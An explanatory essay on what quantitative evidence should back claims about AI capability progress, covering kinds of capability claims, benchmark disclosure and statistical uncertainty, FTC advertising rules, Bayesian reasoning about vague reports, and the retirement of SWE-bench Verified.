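# Standards of quantitative evidence for claims about AI capability progress

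## What an AI capability claim says and what rejecting it means

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, does it reliably, does it better than another system, or is improving at some rate. AI companies make such claims when they release models, and newspapers, customers and governments repeat them. Many come with no description of what was measured. Some people think readers should reject those claims outright. Whether that is a good policy depends partly on the kind of claim and partly on what "reject" means.

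The claim that OpenAI's agents got much better at research during 2026 doesn't specify a task or a score. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) specified both. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from an estimated 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A September report in the same series and of the same title (2026) described how OpenAI produced similar figures for January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the time a person would have needed and left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

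The longer version gives readers details they can dispute. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (Infobae, 2026). To illustrate with invented proportions, if monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and serving code the rest, the overall success rate would be about 36%. An even split would raise it to 52%, even if agents got no better at either job.

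### The working terms

The metric is the quantity that someone reports as evidence, here the share of tasks that agents completed without help. It is easy to confuse with the quality it is meant to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. An evaluator who cares about correctness still has to choose a formula for measuring it, and one who forgets making that choice cannot ask whether the formula was a good one.

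The method is everything another person would need to produce or check the result: the version of the system, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the human help and the scoring. For example, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They reported the model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6), the software that ran it, the five times a person had to step in, and the cost of about $1,000. This was an open-world evaluation, a long, realistic task that evaluators give an agent a few times at most and judge mainly by closely reading what it did.

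A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A well-known example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A benchmark becomes saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them or bounds their ability. Kapoor and colleagues note Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model had saturated many of the company's most concrete evaluations.

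Most tests are designed to measure a construct, an ability such as reasoning that nobody can observe directly. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, contrasts constructs with criteria, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model will work as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports a conclusion about the construct.

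A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the iPhone trial, a program called OpenClaw gave the model a browser and a command line. Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance. For example, OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without changing the model itself, by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

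Finally, uplift is how much more people accomplish with AI than without it, so it is a property of the people and the system together. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware with a model's help even if the model cannot do so alone. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) distinguish this possibility from claims about the model.

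### Five kinds of claim

People use "can" to mean several different things. The table lists five claims about one task, getting an app into the App Store.

| Kind of claim | Example | True when |
|---|---|---|
| Does it at least once | "The agent can get an app into the store" | At least one attempt succeeds, with no more help than the claimant admits to |
| Does it reliably | "The agent gets apps into the store" | The success rate over a stated range of apps passes a stated threshold |
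| Beats another system | "Agent A is better at this than agent B" | A's success rate is higher on the same apps under comparable conditions |
| Is improving at a given rate | "The success rate doubles every year" | Success rates at different dates, on a fixed yardstick, differ by that much |
| Cannot do it | "No agent of this type can get an app into the store" | No prompt, scaffold or budget within a stated range produces a success |

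One success is enough to establish the first claim, though that claim may be weaker than what people usually mean by "can". Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each fragment of text at random. It will eventually print the right answer to any question, but few people would conclude that it can answer questions. On their account, a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and it counts as trying when its output is best explained as directed at the task. They propose testing whether the model's answer to an addition problem changes when one of the numbers changes and stays the same when the problem is reworded. How reliable the model must be depends on the ability, since even a single instance of hate speech may be cause for concern.

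*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws the same boundaries mathematically, using the probability that a model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. If that probability is below a bound very close to zero, success is impossible for practical purposes. If it is above a second, higher threshold, the model solves the task reliably. Between the two, success may be luck, and the number of attempts matters a great deal. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A system that fails 19 times out of 20 will still succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. A claimant who shows the success without reporting the 50 attempts has supported the first claim in the table but not the second. When OpenAI published case studies of GPT-5 helping scientists, it disclosed that they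 were curated illustrations and "not a systematic sample".

Establishing reliability therefore takes repeated attempts over a range of cases. The 2026 paper *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. On this view, one failed item is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, because the question may be ambiguous or the scoring program may have misread the answer.

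Comparing two systems doesn't require a threshold, but both must face the same test, and the gap between them must be large relative to differences due to chance. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their kind of evaluation cannot rank agents, since results may vary more across a few runs of one agent than between two agents. Even a precise number may not be comparable between companies. OpenAI has proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but objected that scores also depend on the training data and on how each developer splits text into units.

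A claim about the rate of progress must also specify a period of time and a unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a unit that forecasters now use widely, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. The paper put o3, a leading model of 2025, at around 110 minutes. Rates in different units can't be compared directly, even when the units look alike. OpenAI's capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025 and that of the research group Epoch AI by 14 points a year from late 2024, but the two indexes combine different benchmarks, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. The evaluation organisation METR makes a more complete rate claim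 in its study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The claim has a baseline period and a range of uncertainty, so a later study could contradict it.

"Cannot" is the hardest of the five to support. Harding and Sharadin borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A model may have an ability and still fail because of a clumsy prompt. If a hundred independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3%, but only for that prompt, scaffold and budget. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are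 structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It distinguishes inability that engineers impose, for instance by cutting off network access, from inability or refusal that they assume in the system itself. For claims that rest on such limits, it calls for other evidence, either inspection of the mechanism or adversarial validation, in which testers try to make the system do what the claim rules out.

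None of the five claims can be true or false until someone defines the task. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) examines the claim that a system called the AI Scientist "autonomously performs scientific discovery". The system had generated machine-learning ideas, run experiments and drafted papers that reached workshop standard, so the paper narrows the claim to the automation of much of that work in a restricted setting. The problem is worse with "artificial general intelligence". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies several families of definition to the same systems. The systems can meet a definition based on task performance if the choice of tasks is favourable, but they do not meet one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

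### The strict rule and the word "reject"

The strict rule is to reject a capability claim unless the person making it states both its metric and its method. It applies to all five kinds of claim, including "cannot" claims, so a sceptic who says that models are unable to reason must state a metric and a method, just as an enthusiast must. The rule is only a minimum. A claim that meets it may still rest on a bad test, and nobody is obliged to believe it.

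The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog in January that it "genuinely feels" as though two recent models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, had crossed "an invisible capability line", opening up much harder coding problems. This was an impression from use, and he gave no metric or method. A reader who follows the strict rule would reject the claim, but could then do any of four things.

The reader could believe the claim is false and conclude that the models had not crossed any such line. That conclusion is also a capability claim, so the rule applies to it.

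The reader could instead suspend judgement, giving Willison's remark no weight and holding whatever view the other evidence supports. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) begins from the principle that a capability claim is not evidence that anyone has demonstrated the capability. That principle fits this reading and does not imply that the capability is absent.

A third response is to decline to act. A software company might think Willison is probably right and still refuse to reorganise its engineering teams based on a blog post. Conversely, a security team that hasn't made up its mind may prepare for better AI hackers because preparing takes few resources.

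The fourth way to reject a claim is to decline to publish or repeat it. Journal editors do this with results they privately find convincing. In this case the rule governs what enters the public record and doesn't restrict what readers believe.

### A number and a checkable procedure

People who ask for "quantitative evidence" may want a number or may want a procedure that someone else can check, and a claim can have one without the other.

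In its September report, OpenAI gave a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This precise figure measures how long agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output. The 46% success rate is closer to what readers want to know, but the tasks came from the company's own research. Even an outsider who understands the scoring cannot repeat the measurement without those tasks and the records of what the agents did.

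In the iPhone trial, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues published the agent's full logs but no aggregate score. The app is also in the store, with defects such as a sound switch that does nothing. A doubter can use the logs to dispute, for example, the decision to attribute one of the five interventions to a software crash rather than to the agent.

The wording of the strict rule leaves open whether the iPhone trial has a metric, so people who agree on the wording may disagree about the trial. Its main criterion was whether the app reached the store, and one could write the result as one success out of one. If that counts as a metric, nearly every demonstration has one, and the rule requires little beyond a procedure. If a metric has to summarise many attempts or many tasks, the rule excludes the trial, however well documented it is.

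### Who relies on capability claims

Buyers mostly need the second kind of claim, for their own work. A firm deciding whether to automate invoice processing wants to know how often a system gets invoices right, and the system's rank on a science benchmark is only indirectly useful. Investors care more about which company is ahead and how fast the field is moving.

Regulators need results that they can compare across companies and defend if a company objects. Carro and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act already refers to benchmarks in several provisions. Forecasters rely on rates of progress, and many extend METR's time-horizon chart into the future. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they have been extending the wrong line. He reads data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply.

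Safety teams depend on the claims at the two ends of the table. They need "cannot" to be true before they release a system without a safeguard, and a single success at something dangerous may be all the warning they get. Rates matter to them as well. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the findings on Anthropic as a sign that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A safety team that dismisses a true claim (a false rejection) may leave a dangerous ability without a safeguard, whereas a buyer who believes an untrue one (a false acceptance) has usually wasted some money.

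## The argument for rejecting claims without a stated metric and method

Defenders of the strict rule rarely set out their reasoning in full, but most of it fits into five steps:

1. If a capability claim comes with no stated test, nobody can show that it is wrong.
2. People who make such claims often gain from overstatement.
3. Unaided impressions of AI are unreliable, so a claimant's sincerity is no substitute for a test.
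4. People who accept untestable claims make bad decisions.
5. Readers should therefore reject any capability claim that lacks a stated metric and method.

The first four statements are all partly right. The last is harder to defend, because knowing that the evidence for a claim is poor doesn't settle what to believe about it.

### Whether anyone can refute an unspecified claim

In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Mossel (2026) objects to reports that large language models have derived new science or reached human-level intelligence. Mossel's standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a statement is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Mossel adds that researchers must disclose enough for others to repeat the experiment, since otherwise nobody could refute the claim.

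Current practice falls short of this. LLMs learn from vast collections of text, much of it private, that the public cannot search. So when a company announces that a model has found something new, outsiders cannot rule out that the answer was already in the training data, perhaps in another language or formulation. Developers also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to reproduce the result with a complete transcript.

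Reports of discoveries made with AI seldom include the scientist's conversation with the model. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of the idea came from the prompts. Even a single transcript may not be enough, because many LLMs carry summaries over from one chat to the next. Researchers are also less likely to report failed attempts than successful ones, and they do not estimate what the same people could have achieved with the same resources but without AI.

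Mossel commends one study for its choice of problems and limited time frame, but still finds these faults in it. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve, an agent that combines an LLM with evolutionary search, on 67 research problems in mathematics. Many of the problems had full or partial solutions in the literature, which the model might have retrieved. The team did not report the total computation or the full history of prompts and failures, only the final outputs. Because many researchers were working at once, one person's insight could also have leaked into another's session.

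Mossel would count a discovery by an AI system as scientifically valid only if four things are public: the exact training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights (the numbers it learns in training), and the complete log of prompts and responses. No model with private weights can meet this standard, however carefully its owner documents a test. The strict rule requires much less. Mossel's requirements make most sense for claims that a machine originated an idea. The training data hardly matter for the claim that an agent can get an app into the App Store.

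Some of Mossel's own examples count against the premise. In 2022 DeepMind reported that its AlphaTensor system had discovered new algorithms for multiplying matrices, and other researchers then showed that standard search methods could find some of them. A 2023 study credited another system, GNoME, with 2.2 million new crystal structures. Materials scientists later judged a significant portion of them to be unstable or trivial variants of known compounds. The critics did not need the training data, because anyone with the right skills can check an algorithm or a crystal structure without knowing how the machine arrived at it. Critics can therefore refute a result even when private training data make it hard to refute the claim that the system reasoned its way there.

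Readers can also supply a test that the claimant left out. Willison gave no metric when he said that two coding models had crossed a line, but any programmer with access to those models could try them on harder problems.

Popper's principle creates a further difficulty for claims that a system can do something at least once. One success proves such a claim, but no number of failures refutes it. The reverse is true of claims that a system cannot do something. Taken literally, the principle would therefore accept "cannot" claims as scientific and exclude "can" claims, even those already proved by a success. Adding limits to a "can" claim, such as "within 50 attempts, with this scaffold and budget", makes it refutable, which is a good argument for stating a method. But Popper's principle only separates scientific statements from unscientific ones, so a claim without limits may still be true.

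Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues made Mossel's complaint earlier, in *Position* (2024). They urged other researchers to stop making "unscientific AGI performance claims" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They put the burden of proof on whoever makes the strong claim.

### Claimants with something to gain

Every major model release involves billions of dollars of spending and potential investment, so Fodor (2026), in *Against Credulous AI Hype*, proposes reading release documents as advertising aimed at customers and investors. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had reported that Mythos could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model. Fodor checked the test conditions and found that Anthropic had used an imitation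 of Firefox that lacked critical defences, and that nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed. With those two bugs removed, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4% of the time.

Both percentages came from Anthropic, which had stated a metric and described its method. The 72% became misleading when a commentator repeated it without the conditions, and Fodor could correct the impression because the conditions were public. The episode is a good argument for disclosure and for quoting the conditions with the number, but it is weak evidence that interested parties hide the facts.

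A source with a stake in a claim can also be right. Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with Anthropic's Mythos, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it is only a partly independent source, but it had to repair the bugs in its own product. It also volunteered that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

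The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that Mythos had failed to complete a second simulation. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The improvement was real, even though Anthropic had a commercial motive for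 claiming it.

Evidence cited by sceptics can also come from interested parties. Fodor cited an "independent" analysis in which much smaller models found many of the same vulnerabilities, but it came from AISLE, a company that sells its own bug-finding system. A commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* pointed out that AISLE had given the models selected pieces of code to examine and had not reported a false-alarm rate. Other evidence in the same discussion favours AISLE. Its system found five confirmed vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, and Mythos later found one. Nobody knows what Mythos would have found had it gone first. But AISLE's founder, an interested party, reports that the company's system searched curl again after Mythos and found six more vulnerabilities that Mythos had missed.

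People with no product to sell can also leave out details, and the result may understate what AI can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that test LLMs in fields such as medicine and law. The median paper used models 10.45 points behind the best then available on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. This figure is uncertain because most papers did not give a test date and the researchers had to estimate it. Among 746 papers that did give one, the median gap was 3.52 points. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know how many of the findings would change with a better model, but a test of an old, cheap model does not support the claim that "AI fails at diagnosis".

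### What US law asks of advertisers

US advertising law is based on a similar suspicion of sellers, but its rule is more flexible. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. In its policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasoned that an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If an ad mentions no particular support, the amount of evidence required depends on factors including the consequences of a false claim, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable.

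A seller who makes a claim without grounds breaks the law even if later evidence shows the claim was true, though the FTC may then decide not to prosecute or may write a narrower order. The law therefore treats making a claim without grounds and making a false claim as separate faults.

The FTC (1983) generally does not challenge subjective claims about matters such as taste, opinions whose source and limits buyers understand, or exaggerations that ordinary people do not take seriously. One seller claimed this exemption for a television antenna it had called an "electronic miracle". The FTC refused because the phrase reinforced the ad's other exaggerations and the suggestion that the antenna was better than its rivals. By the same reasoning, a company could probably call its chatbot "delightful" without evidence, but would need evidence to say that it reads contracts better than lawyers do.

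In 2025 the FTC applied the rule to an AI capability claim. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it advertised as 98.3% accurate and trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado sold the tool mainly for use on marketing copy and other plain prose, but never tested it on such text. The students had tested the model on non-academic text and posted the results online. On a mix of human and AI-written texts, it was right at best 74.5% of the time, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written ones.

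The FTC failed to distinguish these figures in its own press release, which gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content and quoted an official who compared it to a coin toss. The 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model correctly identified. If the test material was half human and half AI, and both figures come from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, while a coin toss would get only half of them right. The tool was still far less accurate than the ads promised.

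Workado settled, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. The company may now make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. That duty is close to the strict rule, whereas the general law requires a seller to have the evidence but not to print it in the ad.

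Workado's claim might have passed the strict rule. The ad gave a metric, and a trusting reader could have mistaken the sentence about blog posts and Wikipedia for a method. The FTC's test of whether the evidence matched the claim suited the case better, because a result on research abstracts did not support a promise about marketing copy.

### How far impressions mislead

A claimant with nothing to gain may still be mistaken. Altmeyer and colleagues review psychological research showing that people see patterns in random data, attribute human traits to machines, and interpret evidence in favour of what they already believe. In one experiment they describe, participants did better at a task when they wrongly thought an AI was helping them, even when the experimenters had described the AI negatively. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed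 them down.

Altmeyer and colleagues' own experiments concern a different error. In 2023 two researchers showed that a simple statistical model, called a linear probe, could predict the latitude and longitude of places from an LLM's internal activity. The result went viral as evidence that LLMs learn maps of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues mixed noisy coordinates with random numbers and passed them through an untrained neural network. A probe still recovered a rough map. They also trained a probe to predict price inflation from a language model's processing of central-bank statements. The probe predicted higher inflation when they gave the model invented sentences about growing numbers of birds.

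The 2023 study was quantitative and described its procedure, so it would have passed the strict rule. Its admirers wrongly inferred "understanding" from a successful prediction. Stating a metric and a method lets critics expose such a mistake, as it did here, but doesn't prevent people from making it.

Impressions can be informative even though people tend to err. A comment on *Against Credulous AI Hype* quotes an account by Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company, of using Mythos on its own code. Cloudflare gave no bug counts, but it reported that other leading models found many of the same bugs and stopped before showing that an attacker could use them, whereas Mythos combined minor bugs into a working attack. Engineers who watched several models attempt the same job are less likely to imagine a specific difference like this than to imagine that one model is generally more intelligent.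 The opinion of Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, is also informative because of his record. He wrote a highly negative post about AI-generated bug reports in the summer of 2025, then changed his mind within months, after AI tools began finding real bugs. When he later judged that Mythos was not much better than earlier tools, readers had reason to think he would have acknowledged a large improvement if there had been one.

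### Bad decisions in both directions

The Workado complaint illustrates how believing an accuracy claim can cause harm. A university that trusts a poor detector may accuse an honest student of cheating, and an editor who trusts one may reject an article that a journalist really wrote. The stakes are higher when a claim guides public policy. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post, criticizes predictions of early AGI that rest on narratives and improvised models, and calls for the kind of evidence that policymakers use.

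Dismissing a true claim also leads to bad decisions. After testing Mythos, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access and keep logs. A firm that had put off this work because it distrusted Anthropic's announcement would have saved little and left itself open to attack. The premise that untestable claims lead to bad decisions is incomplete because it leaves out the harm of rejecting true claims. The FTC's list of considerations includes both the harm of a false claim and the benefit of a true one.

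### From weak evidence to rejection

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a weak report should matter. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can do some task, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then sees a report that is four times as likely if the model can do the task as if it can't. The new odds are 4 to 4, so the reader should now think the chance is 50%. If the company would have issued the same report whether or not the model could do the task, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20%.

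Suppose that 20 of 100 such claims are true and 80 are false. If claimants issue reports for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, readers see reports for 16 true claims and 16 false ones. If claimants issue a report for every claim, readers see reports for 20 true claims and 80 false ones, the same mix as in the original 100.

A motive to exaggerate and a tendency to be impressed by anything fluent both push the ratio towards 1, but not below it. A vague report counts against a claim only if such reports are more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. This can happen because a company with an excellent result usually wants to publish the details, so their absence may be a bad sign. If vague reports are twice as likely for false claims, the reader's 20% falls to about 11%. For it to fall to 1%, vague reports would have to be about 25 times as likely for false claims.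 A ratio that extreme will be rare, because companies have other reasons to withhold details, such as protecting trade secrets or giving others time to fix a security flaw.

Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise the reader's estimate that the claim is true from 20% to 80%. Ten news stories based on one press release count as roughly one report, so together they would raise it only to about 50%.

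Of the four meanings of "reject", the argument least supports believing that the claim is false. A claim without a stated metric and method usually leaves a reader's belief in it about where it started, or raises it somewhat if the source is informed and would have said something different had the claim been false.

Suspending judgement, or giving a report no weight, is right when the claimant would have made the claim whether or not it was true, as with much promotional material. Altmeyer and colleagues defend a similar attitude, citing the sociologist Robert Merton's view that scientists should suspend judgement on a contribution until it has received detached scrutiny. But giving no weight to any claim without a stated metric or method discards information. Cloudflare's account, for example, should change a reader's view at least a little.

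Whether to act on a claim depends on what could be gained or lost. If the claim has a 20% chance of being true, a precaution is worth taking when the benefit if it is true is more than four times the loss if it is false. At 50%, the benefit only has to exceed the loss. A hospital should therefore refuse to let an AI system diagnose patients based on a claim with no stated metric or method, while a security team may reasonably prepare for better AI hackers based on an equally vague one.

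The argument works best as a rule about what to publish as established fact. Journals and newspapers reach many readers who cannot question the claimant, and their editors can usually ask for the metric and method before printing. The advertising rule similarly restricts what sellers may assert without grounds, but not what buyers may believe. An editor who cannot get the details can still print the claim as someone's opinion, disclose that person's interest in it, and tell readers that no test is available.

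## What must be disclosed before a score can be checked

Suppose a company tells an editor that a model scored 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science test. An outsider then runs the test and gets 74%. The company may have exaggerated, the outsider may have made a mistake, or both may have run the test properly but in different ways. The editor can't tell which without knowing in detail how each of them ran it.

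### Choices that change a score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs that people use to run GPQA-Diamond. The programs word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures (which control how random a model's answers are) range from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant on so short a test, and Epoch saw a similar one when it repeated a single setup, so a six-point gap on a simple multiple-choice test may have nothing to do with the prompt. Epoch also found that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores matched independent runs.

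Scaffolds matter much more when a model works as an agent. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a problem, then runs the project's tests on the model's fix. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. If a company tests its own model in a tailored scaffold and a rival's in a generic one, the difference in scores may come from the scaffolds rather than the models.

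Many companies sell access to open models they host, and the choice of provider can matter even more. The Decoder reports from Epoch's data that one model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests, and in this experiment Epoch counted those errors as wrong answers, which it does not normally do. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) to take GPQA-Diamond properly, but some providers stop it sooner.

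The number of attempts can change a score greatly. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. Companies also change the number between releases. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on GPQA. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used a majority vote of 64 answers for o1 but only 8 for o3. Averaging more trials makes a score steadier but doesn't tend to raise it, while a larger vote often does.

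Evaluators sometimes leave tasks out. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. If a model scored 70% on those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%. The grading method can also affect the score. A program that searches for the letter of the chosen answer may miss one in an unexpected format. Some benchmarks use a second LLM as the grader, and the score can depend on which LLM is used.

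Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives most of this information for the group's own tests:

| Choice | What Epoch discloses |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 484 of the 500; the other 16 did not run reliably on its systems |
| Prompt | The full text, which tells the model not to modify the tests |
| Scaffold | A simple loop: the model takes one action, sees the result and learns how many tokens it has left |
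| Token budget | 2 million tokens, plus 20 million for rereading stored text |
| Environment | A Linux container with no internet access and no record of the human fix |
| Version | A numbered release and a dated log of changes |

The log is essential for claims about the rate of progress. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Mixing old and new scores in one chart would have made the effect of these upgrades look like progress in the models, so Epoch's default chart leaves out the old scores.

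### How much of a score is luck

A score on a short test is imprecise even when the evaluator fixes every setting. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the usual estimate of the standard error is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.16/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, 5.6 points, from roughly 74% to 86%. An announced gain from 80% to 84% falls inside it. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many questions, and narrowing it to one point in each direction requires more than 6,000.

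This calculation treats the 198 questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones. Someone who cares only about those 198 can get a precise average by running the test many times, but more runs won't show how the model would do on other questions. Executive Gov notes that NIST, the US standards agency, treats performance on the fixed set and performance on the larger pool as separate measures that need different calculations. In the same 2026 publication, NIST tested a statistical model on results from 22 leading LLMs and found that in many cases it quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

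Comparing two models properly requires their results on each question. Suppose model A answers 158 of 198 questions correctly and model B answers 166. If their results differ on only 10 questions, B got 9 of those right and A got 1. Two equally good models would split at least that unevenly about 2% of the time. If their results differ on 40 questions, B got 24 of those right and A got 16, and two equally good models would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell these cases apart, and so can't judge how strong the evidence is.

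Sometimes companies don't even give the number of tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or vetting. A gain of 4.6 points would be well within the 95% interval with 200 tasks, but well outside it with 2,000.

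### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A full account of how a test was run may not reveal faults in the test itself. For example, Epoch has disclosed most of its procedure for running SWE-bench Verified, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. Companies soon used it as a standard measure of coding progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations of the models.

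OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description, such as tests that covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

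The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5–10% error rate Epoch had estimated. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading models would already have been close to it.

Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. The hidden tests for one of these required a specific parameter, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a later version of the software in its written reasoning. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might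 have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

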